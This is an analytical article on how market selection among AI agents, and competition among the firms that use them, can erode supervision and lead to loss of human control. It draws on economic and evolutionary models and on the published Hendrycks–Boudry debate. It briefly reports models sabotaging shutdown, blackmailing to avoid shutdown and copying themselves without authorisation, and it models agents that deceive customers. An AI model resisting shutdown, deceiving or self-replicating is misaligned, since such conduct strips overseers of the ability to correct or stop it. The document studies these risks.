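# How market competition selects among delegated AI agents, and how this can lead to loss of control

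## Basic ideas of delegation, selection and control

Companies increasingly hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and making choices without a person approving each one. Such agents answer customers, order stock, set prices and write code. A company that runs several of them tends to keep those that bring in money and drop the rest, and since software costs almost nothing to copy, a successful agent can soon be running in hundreds of places. Competitors do the same, and over time the market changes which kinds of agents exist, without anyone having planned it. The agents that do well in this process may not be the ones that best serve their owners or the public, and people may find the result hard to undo. The study of this process draws on principal-agent theory from economics and the theory of natural selection from biology.

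### Delegation and agency loss

In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, called Claudius, kept the inventory, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes from its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before any conversation. In these instructions, the model was the owner of a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers.

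In this case, Anthropic was the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to decide on the principal's behalf. The vocabulary is much older than AI. In 1973, the economist Ross wrote that an agency relationship exists whenever one party acts for another in some domain of decisions, as an employee does for an employer.

Delegation saves the principal work but usually brings some loss. Seven Pillars Institute's *Agency Theory* defines agency loss as the difference between the best possible outcome for the principal and the outcome the agent produces. To use invented figures, if the shop could clear 500 dollars a week at best and Claudius clears 420, the agency loss is 80 dollars a week. The real Claudius priced naively at first, and Anthropic put a second AI agent above it as chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store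 makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that direct discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, though the overall results were mixed.

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished two obstacles that keep a principal from simply insisting on the best outcome. The first is hidden action, where the principal cannot observe what the agent does and cannot infer it from the outcome, which depends partly on chance. A patient cannot tell from the outcome how diligent a physician has been, because diligent physicians also lose patients. Similarly, a bad week in the shop might come from careless buying or from an empty office. The second is hidden information, where the principal may see the action but does not know something the agent has observed, and so cannot judge whether the action was right.

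A related gap in knowledge appeared in an experiment that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees over a week. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models negotiated better prices, and that the people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out. They could see what their agent had paid, but not what a better one would have paid.

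Arrow's typical agent is a person who dislikes effort. AI agents need not dislike it, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that developers could in principle design training rewards that prevent shirking. But a reward function, like a contract, cannot cover every case, so even when AI agents are clearly optimising, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". It may also be unclear who the principal is. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent may serve while apparently working for the user.

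### What selection requires

Agency theory is mostly about getting a given agent to behave. Selection is change in the make-up of a whole population that happens because some variants leave more copies than others or disappear less often. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in those rates (heredity).

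Lewontin's conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so they can apply to culture as well as genes. They also do not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster. The variants do not have to be alive either. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. With a chemical that inhibited copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness depends on its environment, which for an AI agent includes its customers, its rivals and the law.

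Prompts and configurations are the easiest things to copy in an AI market, because they are text files that a firm can start using in another branch within minutes. A model spreads when developers run more instances of it, or when customers switch to it from another model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the large cost of training a model over millions of instances. The paper lists selection pressures as one of seven risk factors for systems of many agents. Firms also multiply, though more slowly, when they open branches or when others imitate them. A lineage is a group of agents that descend from the same model, prompt or training recipe and share its traits.

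The market often tests something other than what people copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact as wholes with their environment and so determine which copies get made. A prompt is roughly a replicator, and the running agent, or the firm around it, is the interactor. A mediocre prompt can therefore spread because the firm using it has a good location. Selection can also favour a variant at one level and work against it at another. In Lewontin's example, the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle outcompetes the normal one inside the organism, but organisms that contain only the mutant die. Similarly, an agent that wins every contest for budget inside a company could ruin the company.

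The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that actual markets for AI agents meet the three conditions, but this is disputed.

### Fitness and what it leaves out

Fitness is the rate at which a variant gets copied or kept, whatever its value to anyone. It is easily confused with profit, and profit with benefit. Anthropic eventually had Claudius open shops in New York and London because, by the company's account, employees outside San Francisco felt left out. Claudius was therefore copied because staff wanted it, regardless of its earnings. Loss-making weeks did largely disappear in the same phase, but people were reworking the system throughout, so the improvement is not evidence of selection among rival shopkeepers.

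A firm's profit in turn differs from its principal's interest. Anthropic ran the shop mainly to learn how a model handles commerce. An ordinary owner wants money, but also wants to keep customers next year and avoid lawsuits, and this month's accounts measure neither. The principal's interest also differs from the public's. Arrow suggested treating society as a principal and a polluter as its agent, since society cannot fully monitor what the polluter does. On that view, a firm with an AI agent is both society's agent and the AI's principal, and in each relationship the agent can fail to serve the principal's interest. Economists who study multitask incentives have analysed one way this happens, when rewards for measured results draw effort away from everything else.

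### The replicator equation

The standard description of selection in a large population is the replicator equation. In words, a variant's share grows when its fitness exceeds the average and shrinks when it falls short, and the further from the average, the faster. Let x be the variant's share of the population, f its fitness and F the average fitness of all variants, weighted by their shares. One period later the share is

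x′ = x · f / F.

In continuous time, with f and F now standing for growth rates, the equation becomes dx/dt = x (f − F).

Suppose there are two types of sales agent. A cautious one checks what it tells customers and returns 100 a period to the firm that runs it. An unchecked one skips the checks and returns 105. It also harms people whose losses do not appear in the firm's accounts. Assume that the number of copies of each type grows in proportion to its returns, and that the unchecked type starts at 1 per cent of all agents. The average return is then 100.05, and after one period the unchecked share is 0.01 × 105 / 100.05, or 1.05 per cent, a change that hardly anyone would notice.

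The average F is the same for both types, so it cancels when we divide one share by the other. The ratio of unchecked to cautious agents therefore grows by a factor of 1.05 each period. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 periods. Growth from 1 per cent of the population to 10 per cent takes up more than half of that time. The unchecked type needs another 94 periods to grow from half the population to 99 per cent.

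The speed of this change depends on the length of a period and on what drives the copying. Ninety-four periods is less than two years if firms revise their line-up weekly, but more than 23 years if they do so quarterly. If each agent costs 90 to run and firms expand in proportion to what remains, the unchecked type has 15 left against the other type's 10, and it reaches half the population in about 11 periods. For comparison, Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one type of pollen beats another by 2.7 to 1, enough to cut the loser's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. With an advantage of 5 per cent, the same cut would take 47 generations.

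The calculation does not include harm to outsiders, so unchecked agents would spread at the same speed whether each one cost outsiders 2, 20 or 2,000 per period. If the cost is 20, firms' average return rises from 100 to 105 as these agents take over, but the average return net of harm falls from 100 to 85.

### Evolutionary stability

A population is evolutionarily stable if no rare variant can enter it and spread. Let E(X, Y) be what an agent of type X earns when it interacts with agents of type Y. A population of type A is stable against a few agents of type B if E(A, A) is greater than E(B, A). It is also stable if those two are equal and E(A, B) is greater than E(B, B), because B agents then earn less than A agents once they begin to meet each other.

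The cautious population fails the test because an unchecked newcomer earns 105 while the residents earn 100. The unchecked population passes because a lone cautious agent earns 100 while its neighbours earn 105, so cautious agents become rarer. Passing the test shows only that newcomers cannot spread. Everyone, taken together, is worse off in the unchecked population, even though it is the stable one.

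When returns depend on the mix of agents, there may be no stable population with only one type. For example, if customers grow wary as unchecked agents become common, these agents might return 105 − 10x, where x is their share. Their advantage over checked agents then disappears at x = 0.5, where both return 100. Their share grows when it is below half and shrinks when it is above half, so the market settles at an even split.

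### Markets as selection

Economists applied this reasoning to firms long before AI agents existed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that nobody can maximise profit under uncertainty, because any action has a range of possible outcomes, and that economics doesn't need to assume that firms do. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their reasoning. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

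Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. Soon the only people still moving are on that road. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. Selection causes this change without any learning, which is a change within one agent, for instance when developers retrain it or when it consults notes on earlier sales. A firm that kept its best-earning agents for two years could end up with a very different set, even if it inspected each agent for drift and found none. In AI, selection and learning also reinforce each other, because firms can copy what one agent has learned to all the others, as Hadfield and Koh observe of improvements in data and algorithms.

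Milton Friedman went further in 1953 and used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms behave as if they maximised profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews half a century of work on this claim and finds that it holds only in some economies. Selection can only choose among existing variants, so the winner need only beat its actual rivals, as Alchian had already insisted. Dutta and Radner showed that a firm that maximises the expected value of its owners' dividends keeps limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Different rules best ensure survival. In their own work, Blume and Easley add that prices shift as capital moves between firms, which changes which firms are profitable, and that inefficient firms can end up driving out efficient ones.

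Success can also come from luck. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Borel: if two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when the players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company that tries a thousand configurations will likewise find a few with excellent records. If those records were luck, the copies will not inherit them, so Lewontin's third condition fails and copying produces no systematic change. The 94-period result therefore assumes that returns are steady and heritable, which someone has to establish for any real market.

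### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems without consequences that no one able to act would accept. The definition includes these consequences because an off switch may exist that no one is willing to use. Control can be lost to different degrees.

In the mildest form of loss of control, one firm cannot correct its own agent. Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent has dealt with every supplier for three years, and the human buyers have left. The owners discover that it favours certain suppliers for no good reason. They could switch it off, but the warehouse would stand empty for months, so they keep it. Their customers can still go elsewhere, and a court can still order the firm to stop using the agent. The agent could also make it harder to switch off by resisting. Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which OpenAI's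 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and in which Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These were experiments on individual models, so they are more relevant to a firm's control of its own agent than to society's control of agents in general.

Control is weaker when a whole industry is in this position. Any one firm could go back to cautious agents, giving up 5 out of 105, but it would then lose ground each period to the firms that did not. A regulator could still switch all the firms back at once, so none would lose ground to another.

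The most serious case is a society that has lost that remedy too. If agents ran payments, food distribution and much of the regulator's own work, stopping them might cost more than any government would accept, and no outside party would be left to step in. The time available also matters, because a government might be able to replace such agents over ten years but not in one.

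## Whether AI agents are subject to natural selection

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between the companies and militaries that use AI agents could end with humanity losing control of its future. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies and militaries compete to build and use AI agents, and this competition weakens safety measures.
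2. AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal rates of copying, so natural selection acts on them.
3. The agents that spread fastest will tend to be those that take over human work, deceive people and gain power.
4. Once such agents are more intelligent than people, people will be unable to correct or stop them.

Selection follows logically when Lewontin's conditions hold, but the rest of the argument is empirical. Researchers could observe today how hard firms compete, which agents they copy and why, whereas the claim about agents more intelligent than people is a forecast.

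Lewontin's conditions are the easiest part of the argument to defend. Hendrycks expects many different agents, because companies, armies and private users will adapt general models to their own needs. Later versions need only resemble earlier ones, and developers who train a model from scratch still reuse architectures and data that worked before. Web browsers also meet the conditions. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 and replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. But Chrome spread because it had features users wanted, such as tabbed browsing and pop-up blocking. Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits will spread, so the case for danger depends on the claim that selection favours deception and power-seeking.

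Hendrycks supports this claim by comparing agents under different restrictions. An agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught. The two will usually behave alike, but the second earns more whenever it can profit from breaking the law undetected. Similarly, a company is more likely to give up an agent that is easy to switch off than one that has become part of its daily operations. Hendrycks describes the agents that benefit as selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads copies of them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. This definition is broad enough that it can include an agent that takes over a job because its owner wants the job automated.

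The evidence that competition weakens safety comes from the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers have since moved to neural networks, which learn from data and which even their makers do not fully understand. Developers gave up insight for performance, but this does not show that careful companies lost to careless ones, since the older methods could not do most of what customers now pay for.

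Hendrycks considers it certain that AI agents will be subject to natural selection, but leaves open how intense it will be. He expects it to be intense if agents adapt quickly, differ widely, or are used by companies and countries that compete hard.

### The comparison with breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI systems undergo it, he counts any process that meets the conditions, but his prediction of selfish agents relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Dogs also meet the conditions, but people killed dogs that attacked them or stopped those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became docile.

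On this account, a population is domesticated if people decide which of its members reproduce, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI developed it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and copied itself. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

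Boudry and Friederich also describe how AI development differs from typical evolution in the wild. Engineers change systems deliberately and in large steps, with some idea of what each change will do. They also borrow from one another, so a new system may have ancestors in several lineages. Borrowing blurs the lineages on which selection acts, but it can also spread a single profitable trait faster, just as bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria nearby.

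A clever agent might notice what its breeders want and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but point out that it would have to be selfish already, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. An evolutionary explanation would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, and designers who never reacted effectively. This is a good answer to the worry about scheming agents, but selection can also spread habits that involve no scheming. For example, the unchecked sales agent described earlier leaves out a step that nobody measures.

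Control over copying may also be too narrow a test for natural selection. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents simulations supporting the view that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. A population can change because some members last longer than others. The wholesaler's purchasing agent outlasts agents that are easier to remove, even if nobody copies it.

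Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time, many generations of blind selection could produce agents that resist being switched off.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, think this case may be close. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

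Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses two examples from Müller and colleagues. In Tierra, a simulated environment, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such systems have produced parasites and arms races that nobody designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues see such techniques as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that researchers chose the tasks, so they are still selecting the agents, as breeders do.

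Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring, because selecting for one trait can change others that are correlated with it. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps the organism escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also make the systems better at deceiving people and evading control. Boudry answers that chess programs have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability can increase without resistance to control, but it is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent may have access to bank accounts and other computers.

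*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns about partly successful control, comparing it with antibiotics that kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised and complete.

In his July reply in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called the April paper's view of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An agent that deceives people could also gain leverage over them and, eventually,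 the means to copy itself. They wrote that, given the stakes, uncertainty is no reason to wait.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He added that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about the size of the danger.

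Boudry also denied that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's false markings evolved because they helped the moth's genes spread, but he wrote that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. However, if a firm copies a sales agent because it sells well, and misleading customers raises sales, then the agent's spread does depend on misleading them, even if the agent has no goals of its own.

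### Competitive markets

A competitive market lies between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Müller and colleagues note that when anyone can download and modify a model, many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. They think this resembles ecology more than breeding. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs through separate decisions, and their different tastes pulled the breeds in different directions.

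Firms choose AI agents much as breeders choose dogs, but the market also selects among the firms. Medieval farmers did not usually lose their farms over their choice of dog, whereas a firm that chooses agents its market does not reward can go bankrupt, and its criteria for choosing agents disappear with it.

Suppose one firm in the earlier example values caution and copies only cautious agents. Even if it never runs an unchecked agent, its rivals' unchecked agents still spread faster. A person made every decision to copy an agent, so the agents count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test, yet the population has shifted towards unchecked agents.

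The outcome would be different if customers recognised unchecked agents and avoided them. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Safety failures could ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed lapses in the company's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks also cites aviation but credits regulation. The US regulator has to approve new aircraft designs, and deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. Both explanations depend on someone being able to identify an unsafe airline or aircraft.

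This is harder with AI agents. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems are more opaque than aircraft and have too many uses for regulators to foresee every way they might fail, but they see no reason why either problem should favour selfish systems in particular. Boudry adds that newer models have scored better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is some evidence that companies can select for good behaviour under competition, at least for behaviour that the tests cover.

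### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 helps to state the disagreement precisely. Give each agent a number z for the trait in question. Let w be the agent's fitness and F the average fitness, as before. The change in the average of z over one period, written Δz̄, is then given by

F · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz).

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The remaining term, the copying term, covers changes to agents from one period to the next, such as retraining or an edited prompt. In it, Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, and E is the average over all agents.

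Hendrycks cites the equation because nothing in it is specific to biology. It applies equally to breeding and wild selection, so it can't be used to decide which of the two a market resembles, but it does show what each side has to establish. Hendrycks expects the selection term to be positive for deception and power-seeking, while Boudry and Friederich expect it to be negative because developers discard systems that show these traits. Boudry's point that AI companies retrain models that deceive concerns the copying term.

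In the example, cautious agents return 100 and unchecked ones return 105. Let z be 1 for an unchecked agent and 0 for a cautious one. The average of z is then the unchecked share, x, and the selection term is 5x(1 − x). If x starts at 1 per cent and there is no retraining, it rises to 1.05 per cent, as it does under the replicator equation.

Now suppose developers find 2 per cent of the new unchecked copies in each period and retrain them to carry out the checks. The copying term is −105 × 0.02 × x, or −2.1x. The two terms cancel when 5(1 − x) = 2.1, which gives x = 0.58. The unchecked share grows when it is below 58 per cent and shrinks when it is above, so the market settles there. Retraining also slows the spread of the unchecked type, which takes about 206 periods to grow from 1 per cent to half the population, compared with 94 without retraining.

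If developers repair a fraction r of unchecked copies, the unchecked share settles at 1 − 21r, so the unchecked type dies out once r reaches 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Developers can therefore eliminate the type even if they miss most of the copies, as long as they remove it faster than its higher returns can replace it.

This result is encouraging, but the threshold depends on the size of the advantage. When each agent costs 90 to run, the types grow in the ratio 15 to 10. Developers would then have to repair a third of all unchecked copies in every period to eliminate them, and a repair rate of 2 per cent would leave the unchecked type at 94 per cent. Developers also have to find unchecked agents before they can repair them. With the original figures, if developers inspect one copy in ten and their tests recognise 40 per cent of the unchecked agents they inspect, the repair rate is 4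 per cent and 16 per cent of agents remain unchecked.

The calculation also assumes that all unchecked agents are equally easy to find. The comparison with antibiotics matters when some are harder to find than others. Suppose developers repair 10 per cent of ordinary unchecked copies. For every 105 such copies, 94.5 remain unchecked, so the type loses ground to the cautious agents. If a variant appears that the tests never detect, all 105 copies remain unchecked and it spreads as though there were no repairs. Because of the repairs, it also gains 11 per cent a period on the ordinary unchecked type. Müller and colleagues are therefore right to worry about imperfect control, but only if such variants arise and developers do not improve their tests in time.

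Retraining can also make agents worse. Suppose both types return 100, so selection favours neither, but retraining on sales figures turns 1 per cent of cautious copies into unchecked ones each period. The unchecked type grows from 1 per cent to half the population in about 68 periods, faster than it did through selection. A market could thus fill with deceptive agents even if Boudry is right that deception in AI comes from training rather than natural selection.

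The equation also applies to whole firms, with z as the unchecked share of a firm's agents and w as the firm's growth. The selection term then measures the effect of market competition between firms, and the copying term measures the effect of managers' changes to their own agents. Hendrycks's prediction holds only if the market's effect outweighs the managers'. In the example, managers have little commercial reason to counteract the market, because each repair lowers an agent's returns from 105 to 100.

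### Deployed agents in 2026

How far real agents meet Lewontin's conditions has to be assessed system by system. In a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) proposed that auditors check whether agents can start new instances, whether their prompts, memories or code persist, and what might alter them. Auditors would also check what determines which versions last, such as sales or user engagement, and which outside tools and computers the agents can reach.

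Heredity is strong in one respect, because firms can copy an agent's prompts and code exactly. They could also copy what an agent has learned. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run, and these revisions could be copied with the agent. But selection for higher returns requires the returns to be heritable too. A prompt that sells well in one shop may fail with other customers, and may produce different behaviour once the developer replaces the underlying model.

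Agents probably differ more in their prompts, tools and memories than in their models, since many agents share a model. If every agent in a market ran on the same model, firms might be unable to get rid of a bad tendency in that model by choosing among prompts.

In the cases described so far, including that of the shopkeeper Claudius, people decided which agents to keep or replace. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents automatically, but it uses tests that researchers chose. Some AI systems can already copy themselves, however. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which systems did so without an explicit prompt, and a 2026 study in which language models exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues do not claim that these abilities evolved. Evolution also requires variation, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer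 viruses replicate without any source of it.

These cases resemble breeding more than an ecosystem, but they do not show how strong selection is among commercial agents. Boudry and Friederich argue from concepts and historical comparisons, and neither the reply by Müller and colleagues nor the letter by Rana and Singh contains data. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model changes. If a firm also recorded what each agent earned and how it behaved, it could estimate both terms of the Price equation for its own agents and see whether its repairs were keeping up with selection.

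## Why competing firms reduce supervision of their agents

Developers can repair unchecked agents only if somebody finds them, which usually takes review. In review, a person looks at what an agent has done or is about to do, and can reject it. This catches errors, but it takes time and reviewers must be paid. Suppose an agent drafts 400 replies to customers a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes 20 hours a day, or the work of two and a half full-time employees. A faster agent lowers the cost of drafting, but each draft still takes three minutes to review.

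### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. An owner with formal authority can always overrule an agent, but this only helps if she knows enough to choose better. If she doesn't, and the agent's aims are close enough to hers, her best option is to approve whatever it proposes, which gives the agent real authority.

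In their model, an agent investigates several possible projects and learns what they are worth with probability e. The owner investigates too, and learns the same with probability E. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, which earns her B. If only the agent succeeds, it proposes its own favourite, which earns her αB on average, and she approves it. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. The owner's expected profit is

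E · B + (1 − E) · e · α · B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her investigation. She does best by investigating until the marginal cost equals (1 − αe)B. She therefore checks less when the agent is more capable or when its interests are closer to hers.

For example, suppose B = 100, α = 0.8 and g(E) = 50E². The owner's best choice of E is then 1 − 0.8e. If the agent succeeds half the time, she informs herself in 60 per cent of cases and approves a proposal she cannot judge in 20 per cent. If the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, these figures become 28 and 65 per cent. Checking less is her best response to the more capable agent, and her expected profit rises from 58 to 76.

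An owner with more agents also informs herself about each one less often. If she has ten of the better agents and the cost depends on her total effort, she does so in less than 3 per cent of cases. Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a product sells for two years before a better one replaces it, and the owner can delay the launch to investigate. If α is 0.8 and we ignore interest, the delay is worthwhile only if she would learn the truth within six months on average. If the product sells for only six months, she would have to learn it within about six and a half weeks. Competition that shortens the life of products therefore gives owners a reason to approve proposals without reading them.

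Aghion and Tirole also found that overloading a boss has an advantage, because employees who expect to be left alone put more effort into finding good projects. AI agents need not respond this way, so the advantage may not carry over. The model also assumes that approving a proposal blindly is better, on average, than doing nothing. That assumption fails if an agent's mistakes are rare but very harmful.

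### When dropping review pays

Suppose a firm gains 10 per period by dropping review, and that without review there is a 1 per cent chance each period of a failure that costs 1,500 in total. The expected loss is 15 per period, so a firm that bore all of it would keep its reviewers. But some of the loss may fall on customers, suppliers or strangers. If the firm bears only a share φ, its expected loss is 15φ, and it gains from dropping review whenever φ is less than two thirds.

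Bankruptcy can push φ below this threshold. A firm worth 600 can lose at most 600, or 40 per cent of the cost of the failure, so its owners profit from dropping review even if a court would hold the firm liable for the full cost. Only a firm worth at least 1,000 has enough at stake to justify keeping review.

Competition gives a firm more reason to drop review. If its rivals have already dropped review and cut their prices, a firm that keeps its reviewers may lose customers worth, say, another 6 a period. Dropping review is then worth 16 a period, more than the full expected loss of 15, so even a firm that bears every cost of a failure would do it. Society as a whole still loses 5 a period for every firm that stops reviewing, because the 6 only moves from one firm to another.

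Selection can reduce supervision even if no firm makes this calculation. Suppose firms that don't supervise their agents grow 10 per cent faster than firms that do, but each has a probability q per period of a failure that destroys it. The ratio of unsupervised to supervised firms is then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − q) each period. It grows as long as q is below 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, because the survivors and their imitators grow fast enough to replace the losses. If q is 1 per cent, unsupervised firms go from 1 per cent of the market to half of it in about 54 periods, although 42 per cent of the original ones have failed by then. If q is 5 per cent, this takes about 104 periods, and fewer than one in 200 of the original firms survive.

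Owners may not know those odds, and few would accept them if they did. A firm with a 1 per cent chance of failure in each period has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 periods unharmed. If it does, its managers might conclude that the reviewers had been unnecessary.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so about the same fraction of unsupervised firms disappears in each period. If their agents belong to one lineage, a single flaw could destroy most of these firms at once.

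### A race between developers

A firm that builds AI systems may also cut safety work to finish before its rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race of W rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety procedures, which cost money, or skips them and works s times as fast. Teams earn money from intermediate products, and the first to finish wins a prize. A team that always skips the procedures has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned.

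Teams can follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, which starts safe and then copies the other team's last move. Teams tend to imitate those that earn more, so successful strategies spread.

In a short race, the prize outweighs all other income. Suppose it is worth 100 for each round that a safe team needs to finish, and that unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe team then earns the equivalent of 150 a round if it wins and avoids disaster. Teams that finish together split the prize. With p at 0.6, the average earnings per round are:

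| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 60 | 30 |

Skipping safety pays more whatever the other team does. Yet two safe teams earn 50 each, and two unsafe teams only 30.

In general, both teams are better off safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But safe conduct spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), because only then is one safe team more likely to convert an unsafe population than one unsafe team is to convert a safe population. For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the teams do better by taking the risk. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough for safe conduct to spread. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where the teams would all prefer safety but unsafe conduct spreads. A race can fall in this zone even if the risk per round is small. If a safe team needs 100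 rounds, an unsafe one needs 67, and a 1 per cent risk in each adds up to a 49 per cent chance of disaster.

The conditional strategy does not help in a short race, since a team that starts safe has already fallen behind by the time it reacts. More competitors make the problem worse, because at least one of them is likely to skip safety and win. As the number of teams grows, the dilemma zone expands until no level of risk is high enough to make safe conduct spread.

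These results depend on who wins the prize after a disaster. Han and colleagues assume that a safe team facing an unsafe one gets none of the prize, even if the unsafe team is ruined. If the surviving team took the prize instead, caution would be more profitable, and the dilemma zone for s = 1.5 would shrink from 0.33–0.78 to about 0.58–0.59. The original assumption fits a disaster that turns the public against the whole industry, while the alternative fits one that sends a firm's customers to its rivals.

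In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and careful strategies usually spread. A company that sells an agent's services month by month is probably closer to this case than a laboratory that expects the first powerful system to win everything. Careful strategies can spread even when the teams would earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases. But they measure welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to users and bystanders.

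Han and colleagues built the model partly because data on the race were hard to obtain, which is still a problem. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list delegation to AI and competition among AI developers as areas for future research, and call for better links between such models and real-world data.

### How people supervise coding agents

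Most of the available data on supervision come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

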